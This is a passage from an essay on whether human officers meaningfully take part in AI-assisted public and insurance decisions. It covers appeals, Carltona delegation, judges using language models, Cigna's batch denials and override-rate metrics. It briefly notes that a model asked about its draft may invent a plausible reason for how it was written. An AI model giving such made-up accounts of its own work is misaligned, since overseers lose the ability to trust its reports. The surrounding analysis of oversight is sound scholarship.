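Each claimant would in effect accept a risk of error 3 percentage points higher in return for an officer's attention. If a wrong decision does £5,000 worth of harm, participation must be worth at least £150 to each claimant to justify the added risk.

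Many people might give up human participation in exchange for an accurate decision they can appeal. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued having a human decide about as much as a 20-point cut in wrongful rejections. But they were choosing between hypothetical systems, and a claimant who lost her benefit after accepting such a trade might reasonably regret it.

The calculation depends on counting errors, but nobody directly observes whether the claimant meets the walking rule. The office would probably measure errors by asking experienced officers to decide a sample of claims carefully, so even the 4% figure would depend on human judgment. If those officers made the system's mistake of asking whether she can walk 50 metres at all, they would record a wrongful refusal as correct.

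Hardship fund decisions may have no single correct answer, so the office can't count errors in them this way. An instrumentalist can still complain that two families in the same position received different amounts, but consistency alone doesn't determine which amount both should get.

The officers' 700 mistakes could also do less harm than the system's 400. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 350 people and wrongly pays 50, while the officers, who give claimants the benefit of the doubt, wrongly refuse 250 and wrongly pay 450. The officers make 300 more mistakes but leave 100 fewer people without money they are entitled to. Whether this is better depends on how bad it is to pay people who don't qualify.

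It also matters who suffers the mistakes. If 200 of the system's errors fell on 500 claimants with relapsing conditions, the system would be wrong about 40% of them, and an overall error rate of 4% would hide this. But correcting the model once might fix a concentrated fault for everyone. Officers also aren't always more lenient than the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

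Susienka's argument from dignity implies that participation matters only when the stakes are high. Nobody needs an officer to form a view about a £12 travel refund. But higher stakes raise *h* as well as *v*. If courts wrongly imprisoned 700 people when judges took a full part and 400 when a system decided, the high stakes would make the 300 additional wrongful imprisonments harder to accept.

The reply works only if the value of participation rises faster than the harm of a mistake, or if participation is a right that the office may not give up for accuracy. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes ruling out uses of AI that violate minimum rights before comparing the rest on performance. Anyone who counts participation among those rights still has to say whether the office must protect it even if doing so causes 3,000 extra mistakes. For a mostly factual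 rule about walking, these replies weaken the instrumental objection but don't defeat it.

### Leaving it to the appeal

The office could let the system decide and have a person review any decision that a claimant challenges. This would keep most of the system's accuracy and speed while letting any claimant ask for a human judgment.

If one in five of the 350 people whom the system wrongly refuses appeals, and the reviewer is always right, 70 receive their benefit and 280 don't. Green points out that a right to human review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and that many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it. The sickest claimants may find it hardest to appeal. The hiring experiment showed that people like having the chance to appeal, but not how many would use it.

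The reviewer may also start with much the same information as the original officer. If his screen shows the summary, the score of 31 and the refusal, he is much like the officer who read the summary, except that he also has the claimant's letter of complaint. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people judged defendants and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect support affected their judgments. A reviewer who sees the refusal first faces a further difficulty, because his own office has already sent it out.

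The obvious remedy is to have an officer decide the claim again from the file, without seeing the score. The claimant would then get everything that defenders of participation want for her, but later. This kind of appeal still relies on human participation, but limits it to people who appeal.

The office could say that everyone else chose not to ask. That reply is fair if they knew how the office had decided, could see why, and could appeal without much trouble. The letter to the claimant at least mentions the 200-metre walk, so she has something to dispute. A letter saying only that she "does not meet the criteria" would give her very little to dispute.

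### Authorising the whole system

Green would start earlier, with the agency's decision to use an algorithm at all. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, meaning that a person judges a particular prediction or decision when the algorithm produces it. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies give a false sense of security, because governments adopt tools they don't trust and rely on a person to catch the mistakes.

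In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use scores that never change a sentence. If they do change sentences, the court needs to ask whether they are good enough to do so, and a judge's discretion doesn't show that they are.

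Oversight can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

This evidence is mostly about people judging a result a system has given them, so it is a stronger argument against relying on sign-off than against having an officer work from the file. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, where staff who screened child welfare cases were able to override many of their tool's errors.

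He proposes requiring an agency to justify a system in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable, and, through experiments, that any people assigned to oversee it can do so. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must report on the technology's proposed uses and effects and get the City Council's approval.

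Green would let an algorithm do most or all of the deciding when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. He would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion to people, and let an algorithm help only if rigorous tests show that it improves their decisions. The walking rule might therefore qualify for automation, but the hardship fund would not.

If the benefit office followed this procedure, its report would include the 4% and 7% error rates, and elected representatives could decide whether the officers were worth 300 more mistakes. That would be much better than leaving the choice to whoever bought the software, and it would give the office a democratic basis for what it does.

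The claimant could still object that the representatives had approved a system for counting the days on which people can't walk 50 metres, and that the office had refused her based on one walk down a clinic corridor. An audit would help keep the system within what the representatives approved. But an audit of a sample of files might find that the system gets 4% of claims wrong without identifying hers as one of them.

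### Is a good justification enough?

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that a right to a justification is what matters to people affected by automated decisions. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They imagine a man who donates blood because he thinks he has an infection and knows the donation service will test for it. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because a doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

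Popular tools for explaining complex models are meant to give something like motivating reasons. After the model has made a decision, these tools build a simpler model that gives the same answer in that one case, and present the simpler model's workings as the explanation. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation, and would have people give normative reasons for the decision instead. For a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney, these might include how badly he needs it compared with others, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether the ordering respects a commitment to ignore race. They think a model that is reliable and can be justified in this way can be trusted even if nobody can explain how it works.

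This contradicts the claim that the office owes the claimant the reasons that *produced* the refusal of her claim. Babic and colleagues support their position by comparing it with an appeal court, where the judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to find out what actually led the trial judge to the decision.

But they also say that American federal appeal judges typically accept the trial court's findings of fact. That is reasonable when somebody has heard the witnesses, though in the benefit office nobody may have compared the specialist's letter with the claimant's diary. A justification that takes the 200-metre walk as settled could then be well argued and still wrong, so someone or something has to get the facts right first.

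A refusal can also be justifiable even if nobody entitled to refuse has done so. The investor in Stone and Mittelstadt's example could justify every purchase he made with his friend's money and still have no right to spend it. So justifiability is a better answer to the argument from reasons than to the argument from entrustment.

Babic and colleagues still want people to do the justifying, because they doubt that machines should choose between competing values. They don't think every decision needs a justification. Justifying each automated trade on a financial market would make little sense, but someone refused medical care might have a right to a justification. For cases in between, they suggest providing justifications on request. This raises the same problem as appeals, since it depends on who asks. They link their suggestion to earlier work by Cohen and others on putting humans in the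 loop only on appeal.

### Choosing what a person examines

An office could also assign its officers only to the claims where they help most. Suppose it picks out the 2,000 hardest of its 10,000 claims. The system alone would get 240 of these wrong, and 160 of the other 8,000. If officers decide the 2,000 and get 180 wrong, the office makes 340 mistakes instead of 400, and its officers do about a fifth of the work of reading every file.

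Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, propose selecting within each case. An AI rates every aspect of the case, and a person assesses only a few of them. Under their simplest model, the value of asking a person about an aspect is proportional to

*b*² × *V*

Here *V* is the variation in human judgments of that aspect that the AI's ratings don't predict, and *b* is how strongly that variation affects the outcome. If an AI is always too generous but ranks cases as people do, *V* is small and checking adds little. If it gives almost every case the same rating while people's judgments differ widely, *V* is large.

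Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, dividing peer review into ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Human judgments of three well-chosen aspects, combined with the AI's ratings, predicted the reviewers' average scores about as well as human judgments of all ten. However, a language model had extracted the human judgments from finished reviews, and they say this probably makes their results look better than they would be in real use. The reviewers had also been asked to assess each paper as a whole, and someone who considered only three aspects might judge those aspects less well.

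An officer in the benefit office might check the same few points in every file, including whether a specialist had qualified any measurement. That check would catch the caveat on page 87. But if the points were chosen for their average usefulness, this one could easily be left out because it seldom matters, even though it decides this claim.

If the office sends only whole claims to its officers, nobody opens the other 8,000 files. The 160 mistakes among those files are also hard to find if the system selects difficult cases by its own confidence, because it rated these claims as easy. The claimant with the joint disease could well be one of them. Her caveat disappeared before scoring, so the score wouldn't indicate that her claim was difficult. The office would need a rule that doesn't depend on the score, such as sending officers every refusal that involves a relapsing condition.

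Selective review also conflicts with the view that every legitimate decision needs a responsible person to take part. On that view, the office has no right to make the 8,000 decisions, however well its officers handle the rest. Anyone who accepts selective review must think something else, such as public authorisation, can make those decisions legitimate. A more modest view is that only refusals need a person's participation, since a claimant who receives an award has little to complain about, though taxpayers might still want somebody to answer for the awards.

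Officers could review a random 400 of the 8,000 files. They would expect to find about eight mistakes, and the office could use that number to estimate how many it was making in all. The other 152 or so mistakes would stand unless the people concerned challenged them.

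## Do ministers, judges and executives not already sign what others have formed?

People in high office often sign things they did not write. Officials decide in a minister's name without telling her, clerks draft opinions for American judges, and boards approve papers that managers prepared. Few people think all these decisions are illegitimate. If they aren't, the person who signs a decision need not have helped form it, and the officer who approves a drafted refusal may be doing nothing unusual. This objection doesn't depend on how accurate the AI system is.

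### Deciding in a minister's name

During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a factory under a regulation that gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. An assistant secretary in the ministry made the decision, and in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) the owners argued that a commissioner should have made it in person. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, so "responsible officials" normally exercise their powers for them. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, describes the minister as acting through the official. The official's decision is therefore legally the minister's own, and the minister answers for it.

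Later judges applied the Carltona principle to more serious decisions, as the UK Supreme Court recounts in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). They held that immigration officials could decide, on the Home Secretary's behalf, to issue a notice of intention to deport, and that junior ministers could set how long a life prisoner had to serve before the Home Secretary would consider release.

These cases show that the person who answers for a decision need not have formed it. They give much less support to an office where no official forms it. The minister did not have to think about the factory because the assistant secretary had done so. In the benefit office, the officer who clicks is in the position of the assistant secretary, not the minister, and if he doesn't look at the file, no one else in the department will.

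People affected by a decision may therefore want to know whether an official formed it. Thomas Elsbury, who specialises in claims for research and development tax relief, suspected that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, was using AI to reject claims, because its letters were so alike. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny it. In 2025 a tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it had used AI, according to Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*. The order doesn't establish that HMRC used AI.

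*Adams* also limits the Carltona principle. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation allowed detention where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was involved in terrorism. A separate paragraph let junior ministers sign the order. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case, and both sides assumed that he had not.

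The UK Supreme Court held that the detention was unlawful and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. The junior minister had been entitled to sign the order, but the Secretary of State had not decided whether to make it. Lord Kerr gave three reasons for thinking that Parliament wanted the Secretary of State to make that decision personally. The legislation dealt with making the order and signing it separately, the power to detain someone indefinitely without trial was "momentous", and the workload would not have been overwhelming. A later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, had considered every such order himself.

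Policy Exchange, a British think tank, backed an amendment to reverse the judgment's legal effects. But *Escape from Carltona?* (2020), on the blog Administrative Law Matters, treats the result as consistent with the earlier cases, in which the burden on ministers also mattered.

Lord Greene allowed ministers to leave decisions to officials because government would otherwise have stopped. The benefit office can't give that reason if its officers were deciding every claim from the file before it bought its system. It can say only that deciding claims this way is slow and expensive, which may be good reasons for a change.

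### Clerks, counsel and boards

American federal judges hire law clerks, usually recent graduates who stay for a year or two, to research cases and often to write the first draft of an opinion. William Rehnquist, a former Supreme Court clerk, started a public argument about them in 1957 with a magazine article, *Who Writes Decisions of the Supreme Court?* He worried more that clerks could unintentionally slant the memoranda summarising requests for the Court to hear a case than about their influence on the opinions, which he did not think they controlled. Since the 1970s, most of the justices have shared these memoranda, so one clerk's summary may be the main thing several of them read about a request.

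Rehnquist later became Chief Justice and had his own clerks write first drafts, a practice he defended in *The Supreme Court* (1987). By the time a clerk began to write, the justices had read the briefs, heard argument and voted, and Rehnquist had told the clerk what the opinion should say. The clerk was drafting reasons for a decision the justices had already made. In the benefit office the draft comes first, and the officer decides afterwards, if he decides at all. Clerk-drafted opinions are therefore a poor precedent for the officer. The shared memoranda, which were the part of the clerks' work that worried Rehnquist, are a much closer one.

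Some judges object even to having clerks draft their opinions. Richard Posner, an appeal judge who wrote his own, argued in *Judges' Writing Styles* (1995) that reasoning which seems sound in one's head can prove inadequate when written down. If he is right, a judge who only edits may never discover that her decision doesn't hold up. A clerk might tell her that he can't write an opinion that justifies it, but a language model will usually draft one anyway.

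In *IG Markets v Crinion* (2013), the English Court of Appeal reviewed a judgment that the judge had taken almost entirely from the closing submissions of one side's barrister. The court called this "thoroughly bad practice" but let the judgment stand, because a careful reading showed that he had evaluated the main issues himself.

The outcome was different in the Upper Tribunal's *Medpro v HMRC* (2025). A tax judge had refused to let a company and its director appeal late against penalties of more than £1 million. Most of the first 109 paragraphs of her or his 122-paragraph decision came from the two sides' written arguments, without acknowledgement. Where HMRC had won a point, the decision recorded HMRC's argument, and where the taxpayers had won, it recorded theirs. It left out the losing side's argument each time. It also gave no indication of how much weight the director's ill health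 had received. The Upper Tribunal found the reasons inadequate and said that a fair reading must make clear that judges have "brought their own independent judgment to bear". (HMRC's further appeal, on which the Court of Appeal gave judgment in January 2026, concerned guidance on late appeals.)

On this approach, a judge may sign words that somebody else wrote, as long as the judgment is the judge's own, which partly supports the objection. But the appeal judges in *Crinion* and *Medpro* still asked whether the judges below had weighed the issues, even though those judges had held hearings.

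Courts treat company boards similarly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from a company's officers, but the court thought that this chief executive knew little about the agreement himself. The case is about liability, but it shows a familiar failure, in which people approve a decision by relying on someone who has not done the reading either.

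### How is an AI system different from a subordinate?

A defender of sign-off can reply that the AI system did the reading. It processed all 140 pages, while the chief executive did not read all of the merger agreement. The comparison with delegation then depends on whether an AI system can take the place of an assistant secretary or a law clerk, particularly if it can answer questions about its drafts.

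An official holds an office, and an AI system does not, however well it answers questions. One judge defended leaving life prisoners' cases to junior ministers partly because "they too are answerable to Parliament". But this difference affects who may *decide*, and a law clerk, who also has no power to decide, may still draft. An AI system therefore cannot take the assistant secretary's place, but it can draft, and a legislature could pass a statute allowing it to decide as well.

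The ability to answer questions used to distinguish a clerk clearly from an AI system, but the difference is much less clear now. If the officer asks a language model what in the file counts against a refusal, it may well point him to page 87, which he can check. That is as useful as asking a clerk, and quicker. Questions about how the draft was written are harder. A clerk who left out the specialist's caveat may remember thinking it was unimportant, whereas a model asked the next morning may make up a plausible reason from the draft and the file. People do this too, though a superior who knows her clerk has some chance of noticing. And if a separate scoring model produced the 31, the assistant the officer is using may have no more access to that model's workings than he has.

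A subordinate also has duties of her own. She can lose her job or her reputation if she hides a document, which gives her superior a reason to rely on her beyond his own checking. An AI system faces no comparable loss. ICAS's *AI at the tax tribunal* quotes a tribunal's view that "the human who relies on its use bears the responsibility for the accuracy". So when the officer replaces a clerk with a system, he takes on the clerk's share of the responsibility. This difference holds in full, and it means that the person who signs should do more when a machine has done the drafting, even though offices usually buy the machine to reduce his work.

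Officials can object, too. The most senior civil servant in a British department can require the minister to give a written order before the department spends money in a way she considers improper or poor value. A language model can express disagreement, and an office could set it up to attach a warning to doubtful drafts, but the office can also turn the warnings off without anyone outside hearing about it. A clerk who objects can resign or tell an inspector. The number of subordinates matters as well, because any one of twelve clerks might notice that the form has the wrong question about walking. If one model drafts all the letters and misses this, it will probably miss it every time.

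Shared aims matter least. A judge may choose clerks who think as she does, but British civil servants serve whichever party wins the election, and the Carltona principle works even when officials privately dislike the minister's policy. They need to know what the minister wants and apply it faithfully. An AI system might do this as well as they do, but it is hard to tell whether it does, because some of its aims may have come with the product, like the definition of a "high performer" that Walton's recruiter inherited.

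An AI system that answers questions can therefore provide much of the information a clerk would. It can't take over the clerk's responsibility, and its objections carry only as much weight as the office chooses to give them.

### Judges who use language models

The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) gives the clearest account of what a judge kept for himself when using AI. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes it as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind. The taxpayers in eleven appeals about the taxation of offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake, wanted HMRC to disclose more documents. Judge Christopher McNall wrote that he had used AI, mainly to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the AI.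 He described the weighing of the arguments and the framing of the order as "entirely mine".

He also explained why this application suited the method. It was a procedural matter that he could decide without a hearing, both sides had set out their positions in writing, and he did not have to judge whether anyone was honest. The main papers were five sets of written argument with their enclosures, so checking the summaries against them was manageable. The parties had written those arguments themselves, so each side had already put forward what it thought important.

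The decision contains some evidence for his claim. The taxpayers had asked for a broad range of correspondence, and HMRC had objected that this was a fishing expedition. McNall accepted neither position and wrote a narrower order, limited to letters about each taxpayer and to the relevant issues and years. A summary of the two sides' arguments would not have contained that option. Readers still have only his word that he checked the summaries, though he volunteered this, and judges generally need not describe how they prepare.

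In July 2025, US federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi each withdrew a ruling after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not appear in the sources. Senator Chuck Grassley published the judges' explanations in October. Judge Julien Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy. Judge Henry Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used another AI tool, Perplexity, to help with a draft. Both said the rulings had gone out without the usual review.

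These judges thought they were relying on human subordinates, who have duties and can explain themselves. But those advantages help only if the subordinate did the work. A minister could make the same mistake under Carltona, if the responsible official to whom she leaves a decision only clicks to approve an AI's output.

The Association of European Administrative Judges' *Ljubljana Statement on AI* (2025) had warned about this two months earlier. It argues that courts can't avoid the risks by waiting, because a lack of active involvement by judges may lead to "Shadow AI", uncontrolled use that undermines transparency and human oversight. It adds that lawyers and public authorities will go on acquiring AI tools while administrative judges struggle to keep up. This is a reasonable argument for judges to learn about the tools and set rules for them, but less obviously one for using them to prepare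 judgments.

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* in December 2025. CEPEJ's catalogue of court technology now lists 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Slovakia's Supreme Administrative Court, in *Our view on the use of artificial intelligence*, accepts AI as an aid to judges but says that it must not be the "autonomous author" of a decision on the merits. That wording doesn't settle the difficult case in which a judge approves a draft written by AI, because the AI isn't quite autonomous but approving the draft may not be enough to make the judge its author.

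Experience with older tools offers some reassurance that judges don't simply follow machines. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores for defendants and finds that judges often override them, and that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. This is less reassuring about drafted judgments, because they supply the reasons that a judge using a risk score still has to find herself.

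### Adopting reasons that came from elsewhere

Perhaps it doesn't matter who supplied the reasons. On the endorsement view, a decision belongs to whoever understands the reasons for it and adopts them as her own. A judge who accepts a barrister's argument because she sees that it is right has made her own judgment. Nobody would think better of her decision if she had come up with the argument herself.

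Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, gives a version of this for AI. A language model can produce text in the form of a good argument, which he compares to a found object. In his view, the text becomes a reason in a deliberation only when a person critically assesses it, understands its implications, adopts it and becomes accountable for it.

The endorsement view sets a fairly demanding standard, which the clicking officer fails and the file-checking officer meets. The officer who reads only the summary is the difficult case. He understands the draft's argument that a woman who can walk 200 metres can walk 50, sincerely accepts it, and would defend it on the telephone. On the endorsement view, the refusal therefore seems to be his.

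He has adopted only the step from the summary to the refusal, and endorsing that step can't make up for evidence he never saw. He has no view about whether the summary is a fair account of her file, because he has never compared the two. He can take responsibility for its fairness as well, but then he is vouching for something he knows nothing about.

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, reaches a similar conclusion about art made with AI. Choosing among outputs at the end is not enough to make someone the author of a work. Her reasons must be able to affect how the work develops, and she must be able to reject the system's default direction and choose another. Public decisions differ from art in that the claimant has no interest in the officer's self-expression, but she does have an interest in whether his thinking could have changed the system's output.

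### Finding an answer and justifying it

A better-organised version of the reply separates finding an answer from justifying it. In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which others examine whether it is sound. If a chemist dreams of a molecule's structure and experiments confirm it, nobody objects that the idea came from a dream. Rivelli applies this distinction to ethical deliberation with AI, arguing that people may use a language model to find possible answers, but that its output never counts as a reason for accepting one.

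Rivelli supports this with what he calls the Ethical No-Free-Lunch principle, which has three parts. First, no body of data can determine which values a machine should adopt. Second, machine learning works only if somebody builds in assumptions about which patterns matter, and in ethics those assumptions are value judgments. Third, applying a general norm to a particular situation requires judgment from people in that situation. He infers that humans must supply both the values and the final justification.

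The first two parts don't quite support that conclusion. They show that human values enter the system, but its designers could have put them there years ago. The clicking officer could agree with all of this. Only the third part, about applying a norm to a situation, gives a reason why somebody should think about this claimant.

Rivelli's procedure is more persuasive than his principle. Experts state the values that should govern and work with the model to turn them into several competing proposals, each written as explicit steps that people can check. A different group then meets without the AI. It can choose a proposal, amend one or send them all back, and must record its own argument for its decision. Once the proposal is in use, people monitor the results and must revise the proposal if the results are bad. Rivelli designed this procedure for policies and rules. It would be far too slow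 for single claims, but the benefit office could use it to decide how a system should treat relapsing conditions.

Most of these safeguards are there because Rivelli expects people to defer to the AI, which he calls the most serious practical objection to his proposal. He wants the second group to receive several proposals because people who receive only one tend to ask whether it is acceptable instead of looking for something better. This concedes that discovery makes some difference, because if it didn't matter where an idea came from, the group could work just as well from a single proposal.

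The separation works in science because the chemist's molecule has to pass experiments that don't depend on the dream. In the benefit office, the system that proposes the refusal also selects the evidence for judging it, so an officer who relies on the summary has no independent way to check the refusal.

The draft an officer signs may also leave out the best option. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described this problem for scientific theories in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Choosing the theory that best explains the evidence gives you only the best of those you have thought of, and they may all be bad. The same applies to decisions. On the evidence in the summary, refusing the benefit may be more reasonable than awarding it, but both may be worse than awarding it for a year or writing to the specialist. If the draft never mentioned these options, the officer can give a valid justification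 for refusing the claimant and still have missed what he ought to have done.

### Being able to reopen the decision

Ministers can't see the options and evidence left out of their advice either. An official who dislikes a policy can leave it off the list of options, and the minister may never know it was possible. If unseen options and evidence made a decision illegitimate, we would also have to reject the Carltona principle, which lets officials exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name and which any sensible account of government needs.

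A minister, though, can ask what her officials ruled out, call for the original papers, get advice from another department or tell her officials to start again. She rarely does any of this, but they prepare their advice knowing that she might. This suggests that the person responsible for a decision need not help form it, but must be able to reopen any stage of its formation while the decision can still change, and must do so when there is reason to.

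This requires more than a power to override. An officer who can only replace "refuse" with "award" can reject the system's answer, but he can't change the question or find missing evidence. To reopen the claim, he needs the original file, some record of what the system left out, permission to write to the specialist, and enough time. The officer with sixty letters in his queue has little of that in practice. He also needs to be able to recognize a misleading summary, which he may not be if he hasn't read a whole file for two years. The office would have to keep his skills up, perhaps by having him read one file in ten in full.

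The condition "when he has reason to" is the weak point, because a summary that omits the caveat also gives the officer no reason to look for it. If nothing ever prompts him to reopen the question, his ability to do so is not much better than a signature. The prompt has to come from outside the system's own output. It could be a rule that he must read the specialist's letter in every claim about a relapsing condition, or it could come from the claimant, if she sees the draft before he approves it.

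The duty to be able to reopen a decision suits cases where the law lets any available responsible official decide on behalf of an office. It is not enough where a statute requires a particular person's judgment, as the order against Adams shows. The Secretary of State could have called for the papers at any time, and nobody disputed his power to consider the case, but the detention was unlawful because he hadn't considered it.

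## How can anyone tell whether participation was meaningful?

In Gerry Adams's case, both sides assumed that the Secretary of State had not considered the detention order. An office that approves thousands of AI drafts will seldom concede that the responsible official didn't consider a decision. The claimant can't see what the officer did with her file, the officer's manager may see only a name and a date, and the officer himself may be wrong about what influenced him. Several measures might help, but most are better at showing that an officer didn't participate than at confirming that he did.

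### Time per case

The simplest measure is the average time officers spend on each case. In March 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would cover a given test or treatment. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

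Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna later said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. The system is more than a decade old and, as former staff describe it, checks claims against a list, so it is very different from a language model that drafts letters. But the doctors' reported role closely resembles that of the officer who clicks through sixty refusals.

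An average review time can hide a few long reviews among many short ones, so totals are stronger evidence. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even working full time on nothing else, about 340 hours, the doctor would have had roughly ten seconds per claim, which is too little time to read a medical record.

A very short time per case can rule out participation, but a longer time is weak evidence that anyone thought about the claim. An officer may have a file open for forty minutes while he is at lunch, and an experienced officer may settle an obvious claim in two minutes.

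Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Mondaq explains that the plans' own terms required a "medical director" to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Courthouse News also reports that this requirement helped claims of breach of duty and unfair competition survive. The plans had made the power to refuse coverage depend on a particular person's judgment, as the argument from entrustment requires. But the judge was ruling on allegations and did not find that the doctors had worked as the patients described.

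In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the law, and also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

Journalists could calculate this only because Cigna had counted its doctors' cases and someone let them see the documents. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes lawsuits in which insurers denied that an algorithm had handled the plaintiffs' insurance claims, and adds that proving otherwise can be difficult.

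### Two officers with the same override rate

An officer's override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations to him that he does not follow. His agreement fraction is the share of his final decisions that match the AI's recommendations. If every case comes with one recommendation, the two add up to 1 and carry the same information.

Suppose an AI system is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims, each of which must be either granted or refused. One officer overrides the system 30 times, always correctly. Another also overrides it 30 times but picks the claims at random. Since 5% of the system's results are wrong, the second officer will on average correct 1.5 errors and turn 28.5 correct results into mistakes.

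| Officer | Overrides | AI errors caught | Correct results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 30 | 30 (60%) | 0 | 20 |
| Random (on average) | 30 | 1.5 (3%) | 28.5 | 77 |
| Clicking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The selective and random officers both override the AI 3% of the time. A manager who took overrides as a sign of independent thought would rate them equally, and above the clicking officer, even though the random officer does more damage than the clicking officer.

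A careful officer in another office might use a system that happens to get all 1,000 of its claims right. She reads every file, forms a view and agrees every time. Her override rate and results are the same as those of an officer who approves the same system's decisions without reading the files. She differs from that officer in what she would have done if the system had been wrong, but her record contains no such case.

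Her position is awkward for a test proposed by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) in *Humanwashing*. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system look good without disclosing what the human does. They point out that laws that apply only to fully automated decisions give organisations a reason to describe a system this way. They advise asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they say, the claim of a human in the loop is probably humanwashing.

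This is a good question to ask anyone selling a system, but the careful officer would fail it on her 1,000 claims. Her effect can be seen only in how she handles a system's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues also want researchers to survey people about how often they override AI and to watch them at work. Watching would help more here, because she and an officer who just clicks through would report the same number of overrides.

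A low override rate may also reflect employees' fear of discipline. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes internal documents from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses an algorithm to predict how many days of care a patient should need. In 2023 the company aimed to keep stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. An employee could have studied a patient's record, concluded that the prediction was wrong and followed it anyway, which would have kept the override rate low even though she disagreed.

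An office can learn more by checking whether the overrides were right. If a senior colleague decides each officer's 30 overridden claims again from the files, she will find that the selective officer was right every time and the random officer only once or twice. At 45 minutes a file, this takes her less than three days per officer.

Checking the claims on which officers agreed with the system takes much more work. The selective officer's 970 agreements contain 20 errors, a rate of about 2%, while the random officer's error rate is about 5%. To tell those rates apart reliably, the senior colleague would have to decide about 600 files from each officer.

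Appeals seem to be an easier check because claimants choose the cases, but for the same reason the results may not apply to decisions that nobody appealed. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that succeed. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so nobody can infer from the reversal rate how many of the other denials were wrong, although people have since quoted it as a 90% error rate.

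### Recording the officer's first answer

If the officer records his answer before seeing the system's, the office can also measure how he responds to disagreement. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which he changes his answer to the system's.

Suppose the selective officer had recorded a view on all 1,000 claims, disagreed with the system on 80, and switched to its answer in 50 of those. His switch fraction would be 50/80, or 62.5%. Whether he deferred too much depends on who was right in the cases where they disagreed.

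| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He switched | 40 | 10 |
| He kept his own answer | 0 | 30 |

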